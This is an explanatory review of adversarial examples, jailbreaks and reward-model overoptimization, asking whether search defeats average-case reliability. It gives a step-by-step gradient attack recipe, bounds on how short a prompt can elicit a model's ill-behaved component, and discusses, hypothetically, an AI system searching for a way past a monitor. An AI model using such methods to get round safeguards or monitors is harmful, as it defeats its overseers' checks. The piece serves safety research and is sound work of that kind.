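# Adversarial examples and jailbreaks as evidence that search defeats average-case reliability

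## The worst-case argument and what would count as evidence for it

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that an image classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks picked the right label out of a thousand for 75.3% of ordinary test photographs. Its accuracy fell to 38.8% when an attack program called AutoAttack could shift each colour value by up to 4/255 of its range. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all classifiers without such training fall below 10% under AutoAttack.

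The altered photographs are adversarial examples, inputs chosen to make a model err and often made by slightly changing ones it handles correctly. The counterpart for language models is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce output its developers trained it not to produce or added safeguards to block. A universal jailbreak works across many different forbidden requests. In most research on adversarial examples and jailbreaks, the search is done by an outside attacker, a person or program separate from the AI system. The worst-case argument, made by some writers on AI risk, is that a safeguard with rare failures gives no protection once a capable optimizer searches the options the safeguard is meant to screen, and that an advanced AI system would itself be such an optimizer.

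Most of these systems are neural networks, which are very long formulas with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (weights) that turn an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label. To set the weights, developers compute a gradient, a list of derivatives that gives how much the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and then adjust the weights to reduce the error. As Zack Davis explains in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an attacker instead takes the gradient with respect to the pixels and adjusts them to increase the error. Both are doing search, or optimization, which here means any process that tries options and uses feedback to choose the next ones or keep the best. This includes a person rewording a prompt until it works.

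### The argument in steps

Every safeguard contains an evaluator, something that scores, approves or blocks an option. It may be a classifier, a model acting as judge, a test suite or a person. The argument then runs:

1. The evaluator is wrong about some options and passes things it should block.
2. Those options are rare in ordinary use, so random testing seldom meets them.
3. A capable optimizer does not draw options at random. It searches the options that the evaluator should police.
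4. That search leads to the failures.
5. So a low failure rate on ordinary options gives no protection.

Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator wrongly gives top marks to one option in a million. A tester who tries 1,000 random options has about one chance in a thousand of finding such an error. With the same error rate, an optimizer that scores ten million options and keeps the best one has about ten errors in its pool, and it will almost certainly pick one of them if they outscore every sound option. This result depends on the errors getting top scores. If the evaluator made only small mistakes in the middle of the scale, the optimizer would not pick them.

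The proxy score is the evaluator's rating of an option, and the true value is how good the option really is. Overoptimization means pushing the proxy score so far that the true value falls while the score still rises. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend), gives an example from a conference, where the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that rewarding an AI for better compression of its sensory data would motivate it to do science and create art. A machine could score far higher by building devices that encrypt endless strings of zeros and then reveal the key, since data that looked random would then compress to almost nothing. This thought experiment shows only that a competent person can propose a score without noticing what would maximize it.

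The same page states premise 3 outright: "The AI itself will be applying very powerful optimization to its own utility function". The utility function measures what the system pursues. The page predicts many of the failures that cryptographers meet when they face an intelligent opponent. It also uses logical notation as a metaphor for the difficulty. A bridge builder needs one design that stands, ∃d Stands(d), while a cryptographer needs one that holds against every attack the opponent can think of, ∃d ∀a Holds(d, a). Surviving all attacks so far is only probabilistic evidence that a design will hold against every such attack.

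Davis applies the point to evaluators in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. He writes that even a function that judges actions correctly in almost every ordinary case "isn't safe if you use it to drive an enormous search", because the search may find highly optimized options that the function judges quite differently. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws a similar conclusion from computer security. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the host asked whether people could anticipate and defend against ever more intelligent systems, as they do in cybersecurity. Yampolskiy answered that they could keep up for a while but not indefinitely, because "attackers only need to find one exploit".

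He also argues from volume. A system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will eventually go wrong, he says, however much effort goes into verifying it. That is about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions, so even one error per 10¹⁸ would mean about three errors. This argument doesn't depend on search. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks interviews about AI risk into numbered premises, attributes several premises of this type to him, including that nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely and that an existential failure allows no second chance. Adversarial examples and jailbreaks are not evidence for these arguments, which may well be good reasons for worry.

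People who accept most of the argument still disagree about premise 1. In a 2018 exchange that Davis quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would still have "squiggles", inputs that look typical but break the intended labelling, and that a powerful intelligence could find them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed that with enough model capacity and data, adversarial training (finding inputs on which a model fails and training it on them) would probably make a model robust to small perturbations. Davis leans cautiously towards Christiano. If Christiano is right, premise 1 fails for small alterations of natural images, but safeguards for AI agents have to judge a much wider range of options.

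### Average case, worst case and the stakes

Average-case reliability is how rarely a system fails on inputs drawn from an ordinary or test distribution. Worst-case reliability is whether it still works on the most damaging input that a given search can find. A worst-case figure therefore always depends on the search behind it, and researchers have a vocabulary for this:

- Robust accuracy is accuracy when an attacker may alter every test input within a stated limit. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust models for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, range from 27% to 64% on this measure and from 82% to 94% on unaltered pictures.
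- Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack works. The two can differ enormously, since an attack that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may still break every target if the attacker can keep trying.
- White-box access means that the attacker sees the model's weights and gradients. Black-box access means seeing only its outputs.
- An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs against the particular defence under test. A defence that has faced only older, generic attacks has not had much of a test.

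Whether the worst case matters depends on how much harm one failure can do. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behaviour over long periods matters. Developers can then train the system on the decisions that actually arise. It may behave badly for a while when inputs change, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

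Christiano formalizes this. Let T be the number of decisions the system makes, ρ the most that any one decision can change the expected outcome, and k the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes new data into account. The low-stakes goal is to keep the total shortfall from a fully aligned system at most on the order of ρk√T. The shortfall per decision is then on the order of ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and a million decisions, and leaving out the constant factor, the total shortfall is about 10,000 and the shortfall per decision about 0.01. But if one decision can ruin everything, ρ is as large as all the value at stake and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Christiano takes the bound from the theory of online learning, where mathematicians have proved it for convex error functions. For neural networks, he argues only that it is reasonable to expect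 something similar. He also doesn't think low stakes make a world safe, since a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that nobody understands.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) define high-stakes reliability as avoiding even one catastrophic failure in deployment, and they study it with a harmless stand-in. A language model wrote one-sentence continuations of stories, a classifier filtered them, and any continuation that got past the filter and in which a character was injured counted as a catastrophe. On ordinary text, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations, at a threshold so strict that it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. Contractors trying to write an injurious passage that would pass needed 20 minutes on average, or 13 with a tool that used gradients to highlight influential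 words and suggested replacements. After the classifier was adversarially trained, they needed 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it, while the miss rate on ordinary text did not change.

The average-case figure did not change, while the effort needed to find a failure doubled. The comparison is a little loose, because the miss rate was measured at a cut-off near 0.002 on the classifier's scale, whereas contractors writing attacks for the training rounds could submit anything that scored below 0.05, a much easier target. Still, the experiment fairly illustrates the gap between average-case and worst-case reliability, and how limited an improvement in the worst case can be.

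Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, contrast cybersecurity, which aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, with AI safety, which must ensure that none succeeds. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, adds that where the possible impact is existential, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Premise 5 depends on this claim to justify "no protection" rather than "less protection than the failure rate suggests". The claim seems too strong as a general rule, because a safeguard that makes the search twice as long has some value if the optimizer's budget is limited, or if people notice failed attempts and step in. Yampolskiy's position fits best where the search takes few resources and goes unobserved, and the damage is permanent.

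### Two claims that need different evidence

The worst-case argument claims that search finds failures that sampling misses, and that an AI system's own optimization is such a search, aimed at its safeguards. "Own optimization" means search by the system itself, or by the training that shapes it, without an outside attacker.

The baseline for the claim about search is the number of trials random testing needs to find a failure. If a system fails with probability ε per trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − ε)ⁿ, roughly e^(−εn). After 1/ε trials, there is still a 37% chance that a tester has seen no failure, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 3/ε trials. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would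 have to drive at least that far before it knew whether to release the car.

These DeepMind researchers then measured how many fewer test episodes a guided search needs to find a failure. They trained simulated humanoids to stay standing, and trained a model to predict falls using records from the agents' training, when they still fell often. The search sampled many starting postures, ran the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and repeated this until the agent fell. Across five agents, random testing needed a median of about 110,000 episodes to produce a fall, while the guided search needed 33. In a driving simulator, the medians were 1,000 and 5.

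The method worked because the finished agents failed in the same sorts of situations as their earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues say that it would not suffice if the failures looked nothing alike. Premise 4 therefore holds only if something guides the search towards the failure. For example, if a password has 20 lower-case letters and every wrong guess gets the same reply, an attacker faces about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities and cleverness hardly helps. Arbital describes a program that checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake, so a guess with a correct first letter takes very slightly longer to fail. The number of possible passwords is the same, but the attacker can now work out each letter in turn, with at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out the noise in the timing.

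Attacks by outsiders bear directly only on the claim about search. Researchers chose the postures that made the humanoids fall; the humanoids were not looking for ways to fall. Similarly, a successful jailbreak shows that a weakness exists and that a person or program with a certain amount of access and time can find it. It doesn't show whether the model would ever look for that weakness itself.

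An AI system's own optimization could encounter a flawed evaluator in ordinary ways, such as during reinforcement learning. The system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts its weights towards whatever earned more. Where no simple program can score the result, developers often use a reward model, a separate network trained on people's judgements to predict how highly they would rate an output. The reward model is an evaluator, and training is a search over the outputs it scores. If the reward model overrates some strange kind of output, training may drift towards it without anyone intending an attack.

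Evidence for the claim about a system's own optimization has to come from set-ups like that one, where training or the system's own planning raises the proxy score and somebody measures the true value independently. Without the independent measurement, an exploit would look like success. Even a clear result would leave a gap, because training searches only against whatever supplies its reward. It puts no pressure on the system to get past a monitor whose verdicts never feed back into training. The deployed system would have to search for a way past that monitor itself, in pursuit of some aim that the monitor obstructs. A commenter on the Arbital page draws a similar distinction, accepting that we should expect maximizers to maximize very well but calling it "considerably more speculative" that gradient descent may produce a malicious superintelligence whenever it does something impressive.

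## Mathematical results on when rare errors can be found

An outside attacker with no information does no better than a random tester. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so when the error rate drops tenfold, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts on average. If every attacker worked this way, average-case reliability would be a fair measure of security.

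The formula applies to one target at a time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studies repeated sampling from language models, including repeated jailbreak attempts, where p varies a lot from prompt to prompt. For a single prompt, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with n. The average of this chance over many prompts can shrink much more slowly, as a power law (in proportion to n raised to a fixed negative power), because prompts with very small p account for most of it when n is large. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, the expected share of prompts on which all n attempts failed would be 1/(n + 1).

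*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model from statistical physics in which plain sampling follows this slow power law, but the attacker's success rate approaches 1 exponentially once a strong, optimized prompt is added. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the clean power law and explains the reported switch to exponential behaviour as a result of the finite datasets behind the curves. This is plausible because any finite list of prompts has a hardest one. Once the number of samples n is well above 1/p, where p is the chance that one sample succeeds on that prompt, the remaining failure rate falls exponentially.

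An attacker who gets feedback can need far fewer than 1/p queries, as with the password checked letter by letter. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of D inputs, and an attacker may push each input up or down by the same small amount. Generally only one of the 2ᴰ patterns of pushes is best, but an attacker who can see the exact score can find it in about D queries by testing one input at a time. An attacker with white-box access can read the weights directly and needs no queries.

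### Many tiny changes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this weighted sum to explain why image classifiers fail on slightly altered pictures. Write w for the weights, x for the image and η for the alteration. The score of the altered image is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η,

so the alteration adds w·η. If no entry of η may be larger than ε, the attacker does best to give every entry the full size ε and the same sign as its weight. Each entry then adds ε times the absolute size of its weight, and the total is

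ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_D|) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. If the weights have average size m, this equals εmD. The limit on each pixel stays fixed while the total effect grows with the number of pixels.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If each entry is set to +ε or −ε by coin toss, the average effect is zero, and for weights of equal size the standard deviation is εm√D. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so D = 150,528 and √D is about 388. The aligned change therefore has about 388 times the effect of a typical random one. The best of a billion random patterns would reach only about six standard deviations, less than 2% of the aligned change's effect.

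The calculation is exact for a linear classifier, and in one that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the aligned change raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, the explanation is a hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, and that these parts make the networks vulnerable to the same kind of change. They also point out that a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that resists such changes. The argument therefore explains why ordinary training tends to leave errors that small changes can reach, but it doesn't prove that every network must have them.

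### From error rate to distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tied the average-case error rate directly to the distance of the nearest error. Take an image that the model labels correctly and add Gaussian noise, an independent random amount for every colour value with standard deviation σ. The model mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies. Now assume that the error region is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. It exceeds the distance to the boundary with probability μ. The distance must therefore be

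−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function: Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ, and it is negative when μ is under one half.

For the 224 × 224 photograph, the noise has a length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of about σ√150,528 = 388σ. At an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is only 2.33σ away, about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. At an error rate of one in a billion, it is still only 6.00σ away. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten million means that blind search needs ten million times as many tries, but an attacker who can work out the direction of the boundary has to move the photograph only 2.6 times as far.

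Trained networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula against them. One network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph (σ = 0.08) as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at distance 0.246, and a gradient search found one at 0.189. Across several networks, most test images lay close to the predicted relationship. An adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

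The distance from the clean image to the nearest error depends on the shape of the error region. If the model erred only on the 1% of noisy copies farthest from the original, the nearest error to the clean image would be about 390σ away, farther than a typical noisy copy. But whatever the region's shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A half-space keeps errors as far away as possible. In the 1% example, a typical noisy copy is about 1.6σ from an error, well inside the 2.33σ limit. For the clean image, even a low error rate under noise makes a nearby error likely but doesn't guarantee one.

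Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved a similar bound in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*. They used an artificial task in which the correct label of every input is certain. Points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A gradient search that stayed on the sphere then found mistakes, so all of them were legitimate inputs. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest mistake found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

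"Adversarial Spheres" proves that if a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in D dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√D, wherever the errors lie. With D = 500 and an error rate of one in ten million, the bound is about 0.23.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which let them check each axis. Trained on a million points, it made no mistakes in 20 million random tests, and they estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. Yet 325 of the 500 numbers that set the ellipsoid's shape were outside the range a perfect classifier needs. Random testing would take about 10²⁰ trials to find one of the errors this causes.

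But the same network, given unlimited training data, learned a solution with no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method and argues that it yields a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. The theorem shows that if a few errors remain, they are close to almost every point, but it doesn't rule out a model with no errors.

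Inevitability requires more. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, looked for conditions under which no classifier escapes. They treat an image as a point in a cube with D dimensions, each colour value running from 0 to 1, and consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density that the images of this class reach anywhere in the cube, so that U = 1 if they fill it evenly. Then a random image of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

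1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is above 99.9%. In the 224 × 224 image, a change of length 1 is about 0.25% of the range per colour value, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record.

Pictures drawn evenly from the whole cube look like static, however, and the bound for real classes depends on how concentrated those classes are. Suppose a class evenly fills a smaller cube in which each colour value keeps 99% of its range. U is then about 10⁶⁵⁷, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 15.5, or 4% of the range per value. If each value keeps only half its range, the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129, which is a third of the range per value and plainly visible. Nobody knows U for natural photographs, as Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge. They conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed, because the answer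 depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how one measures the size of a change.

They also show that having many pixels doesn't by itself make a task fragile. If every pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a block of b × b identical pixels, the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows by a factor of b, as does the length of the image. Ordinary classifiers trained on the enlarged digits were much easier to fool, and the researchers attribute this to weak training.

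*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) instead makes an assumption about the network, namely that its weights are random. It proves that various convolutional networks (the standard design for images) with random weights have adversarial examples. Earlier work it cites showed that gradient descent finds such examples in certain other random networks. These results are about untrained networks, so they make it less surprising that training leaves errors behind, but they don't show how many it removes.

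### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

Text has no natural counterpart to a slight change in a pixel. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, measure the attacker's effort by the length of the prompt. They write the distribution of the model's output as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component with a small weight α and P₊ is a well-behaved one. A prompt acts as evidence about which component the text comes from. If the attacker composes the prompt from sentences that P₋ would produce, each sentence raises the log-odds in favour of P₋ by more than β on average. The log-odds start near −log(1/α), so P₋ takes over after roughly log(1/α)/β sentences. To bring the model's average behaviour within δ of the ill-behaved level, on a scale from −1 to +1, the theorem gives a prompt length of

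(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/δ) + log 4).

The logarithm, like Φ⁻¹ for images, changes slowly as errors become rarer. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With δ = 0.01, the formula then gives between one and about seven sentences. The seven-sentence figure is for an ill-behaved component with a weight of about one in ten trillion. Screening the answers adds little protection. If the developer samples n answers and releases only the best-behaved, the attacker needs log(n)/β more sentences, which is 1.4 for a thousand answers and β = 5.

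The theorem's assumptions are strong. P₋ must remain ill-behaved after every possible prompt, and the two components must remain distinguishable by β per sentence however long the text becomes. The paper's abstract claims the result for any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of showing, which is too broad without those assumptions. For example, a model that ignores its prompt and produces a bad sentence one time in a million has a positive probability of bad behaviour, but no prompt can make that behaviour more likely. Real models do respond to prompts, but whether they contain persistent components of this type is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues had no way to extract such a component, so they substituted a copy of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. Prompts sampled from this copy made the original model behave badly within a few sentences. The theorem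 also covers only a model with fixed weights, not a separate classifier that reads the prompt and blocks it.

### Errors that exist but that nobody can compute

A nearby error helps an attacker only if a feasible computation can find it. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in reasonable time. This gives limited protection, because NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases and an attacker can use any error that is near enough. Gradient search found many such errors on the spheres.

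Cryptography can make rare errors hard to find, even for an attacker who can read the evaluator's code. Suppose that the evaluator errs only on inputs containing a valid digital signature for a key that nobody holds. To find an error, the attacker would have to forge a signature. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) defines robustness as safety against attackers with bounded computing power, as cryptographers do when they define the security of a cipher.

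Computational hardness doesn't always prevent an attacker from finding errors. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) shows that a polynomial-time attack can find errors by changing on the order of √D of an input's D coordinates, if the coordinates are independent and the model's error rate stays constant as D grows. Computational limits can also make defense harder. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) constructs tasks for which a robust classifier exists and can be identified from limited data, but no efficient algorithm in a broad class can learn it.

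Premise 4 of the worst-case argument, that search leads to the failures, therefore depends on what kind of errors the evaluator makes. Following a gradient reveals the errors of a smooth score when they have large, well-marked boundaries, but it doesn't reveal an equally small number of errors that look like random strings.

### When the search is for a high score

An outside attacker is looking for errors, whereas a system's own optimization, in the simplest case, selects the option that scores highest. A score can be high because the option is good, because the evaluator has overrated it, or both.

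In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed how people choose between projects based on estimates. Suppose three projects each have a true value of zero, and their estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that project can expect to be disappointed by 0.85. When the true values lie one unit apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best project 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is still 0.54. (The original article printed 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.) This gap between estimate and outcome doesn't make the choice a bad one.

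A larger example, with 1,000 options, allows a comparison with an attacker. For each option, the true value V and the evaluator's error X are independent standard normal variables, and the proxy score is S = V + X.

An optimizer picks the option with the highest score. The largest of 1,000 standard normal variables averages 3.24, and S has standard deviation √2, so the top score averages 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. Value and error have the same spread, so on average half of any score is value, and the chosen option has an expected true value of 2.29. The score overstates this value by 2.29 on average, but the option is still far better than a random one, which averages zero. The option with the highest true value would average 3.24. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which here means halving every score. This removes the average overestimate but doesn't change which option is chosen,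 because the scores stay in the same order.

Suppose an attacker faces the same evaluator, which blocks every option that scores below zero. The attacker knows the true values and wants the most harmful option that passes. An option of true value u passes if its error exceeds −u, which has probability Φ(u). Integrating this over all values below v, weighted by the normal density, gives a probability of Φ(v)²/2 that a random option is worse than v and also passes. The chance that none of the 1,000 options does both is (1 − Φ(v)²/2)¹⁰⁰⁰, which gives an expected true value of −1.81 for the worst passing option. A tester who sampled the passing options at random would find an average true value of +0.56 and might think the evaluator quite good.

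The evaluator limits the attacker somewhat, since without it the attacker could choose the worst of all 1,000 options, which averages −3.24. A stricter threshold helps more. If the evaluator required a score above 2, the worst passing option would average about −0.5, but 92% of the options would be rejected. More search widens the gap between the optimizer and the attacker. With a million options and the original threshold, the optimizer's pick improves to about +3.4 while the attacker's falls to about −3.1.

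### When errors have heavy tails

The optimizer does well in this example because large errors are very rare. They are more common when the error distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In the Cauchy distribution, for example, half of all values lie between −1 and +1, but the probability of exceeding x falls only in proportion to 1/x. If the errors follow this distribution instead of a normal one, the top score among 1,000 options is typically in the hundreds. The true values are still normal, so one that large is practically impossible, and nearly all of the top score is error. The expected true value of the chosen option is about +0.006, almost the same as for an option picked at random.

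| Options and errors | Expected true value of the top-scoring option | Expected true value of the worst option with a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 options, normal errors | +2.3 | −1.8 |
| 1,000,000 options, normal errors | +3.4 | −3.1 |
| 1,000 options, Cauchy errors | +0.006 | −2.5 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove the general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people target it.) They assume that value and error are independent, and they select only options whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of the selected options approaches that of an unselected one as the threshold rises. If the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential and the value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows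 without bound.

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually penalize it for moving away from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence between the new and old distributions of outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence, with almost no gain in true value if the true value is light-tailed. Suppose that rewards above t have probability t⁻³ before training. Training could raise the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand, which would add at least 1 to the average reward for a KL divergence of about 0.013. If the rewards followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 1 would require a divergence of at least 0.5. They prove only that such policies exist, and whether training arrives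 at one depends on how it proceeds.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed rewards by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and running a gradient-guided search for texts with extreme rewards. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. If the errors were also independent of the true value, optimizing against such reward models should keep improving the result. Other experiments have still found overoptimization, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because the errors are not independent of the true value.

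It can fail without any bias that an ordinary test would reveal, as a variant of a counterexample in their paper shows. Suppose the evaluator is exactly right about every option with a true value above −1, and its errors on the rest are normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value. With ten options, the top score usually belongs to a good one. With a million, it almost certainly belongs to a bad one, because only the bad options have errors large enough to reach the highest scores. As the search grows, the proxy score keeps rising while the true value of the pick first rises and then falls, approaching −1, so overoptimization can occur without an attacker.

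An attacker and an optimizer that only maximizes the score can therefore get opposite results from the same evaluator. The attacker doesn't need the evaluator's errors to favour bad options, because it picks out the harmful options that the evaluator overrates. The optimizer benefits from the evaluator as long as large errors are rare and don't favour bad options. If errors are heavy-tailed and independent of value, it does no better than a random choice, and it does worse only if the highest scores go disproportionately to bad options. The attacker's column in the table also covers any searcher that ranks options by its own aims and treats the evaluator as an obstacle, which would include an AI system only if it had such aims.

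## Gradient attacks on image classifiers

A network that labels a photograph correctly should, one would think, also label every copy that looks the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this by searching for exceptions. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest alteration r that made the network label x + r as l, while every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a gradient-based optimizer to minimize

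c|r| + loss(x + r, l),

and varied the weight c to find the smallest alteration that still worked.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reports adversarial examples for every picture tested, in every network. Small changes to a random selection of photographs made AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, label each of them an ostrich. The average change over 64 pictures was 0.0065 of the pixel range, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Many altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on a separate half of the data, so the errors were not specific to one training run.

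These searches were slow. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient calculation per picture. It moves every colour value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the network's error. They tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still easily read digits altered this much. A network that misclassified about 1% of the unaltered digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

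### One attack, step by step

Most later attacks repeat this step many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the repeated version, projected gradient descent (PGD), both to test networks and to train them. On CIFAR-10, with colour values from 0 to 255 and a limit of ε = 8, it works like this:

1. The attacker adds a random amount between −8 and +8 to each colour value.
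2. The network processes the picture, and the attacker computes the loss for the correct label y. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to y. It is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01.
3. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use in training, gives the gradient of this loss with respect to the input. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so the gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers. The weights θ stay fixed.
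4. The attacker keeps only the sign of each number and moves the colour value by α = 2 in that direction.
5. Any value that is now more than 8 away from the original goes back to the limit, and any value outside 0 to 255 goes back into that range. This is the projection, Π.
6. The attacker returns to step 2, typically for 7 to 100 rounds.

As a formula, each round is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sgn(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

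A colour value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 117 and the gradient's sign stays positive, five steps of 2 raise it to 127. The sixth takes it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. FGSM is the special case of one step of size ε from the original picture. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and takes steps that reduce it.

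Repeating the gradient step helps the attacker because a gradient is accurate only near the point where it was computed. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks, and it labelled 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven rounds of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst picture within the limit. To see how much it might miss, the same researchers started it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses were all similar. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledge that isolated, worse points could exist. A robust accuracy figure is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower.

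### Random noise of the same size

To measure what search adds, one has to test the same network on random changes at least as large as the attack's. Szegedy and colleagues did this with small networks for handwritten digits. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did it more thoroughly in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. For each picture that a gradient attack could flip, they measured the smallest flipping change they found. They then tried 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large, and counted the picture as flipped if any of them worked.

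| Network | Accuracy on test pictures | Flipped by random changes | Flipped by a searched change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit network (Szegedy and colleagues) | 98.4% | 0% at size 0.1; 5% at size 0.3 | 100% at average size 0.058 |
| Two-class CIFAR-10 networks, medians (Sutton and colleagues) | 95.8% | 0.2% at 2 times the size; 2.6% at 5 times; 40.6% at 10 times | 90.0% |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet (Sutton and colleagues) | 70.8% | 2.5% at 10 times the size | 94.2% |
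| VGG19 on ImageNet (Sutton and colleagues) | 66.5% | 1.4% at 10 times the size | 97.1% |

ImageNet is a large set of photographs in a thousand classes, and ResNet50 and VGG19 are standard networks for it. The flipped shares in the first row are of training pictures, all of which the network had labelled correctly. In the other rows, the random figures are shares of the pictures that the attack could flip.

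This is the clearest evidence in the image literature that search finds failures that average-case testing misses. For 97.5% of the vulnerable pictures, none of 2,000 random changes fooled ResNet50, even at up to ten times the size of a change known to fool it, so a tester who relied on random noise would have called these pictures safe.

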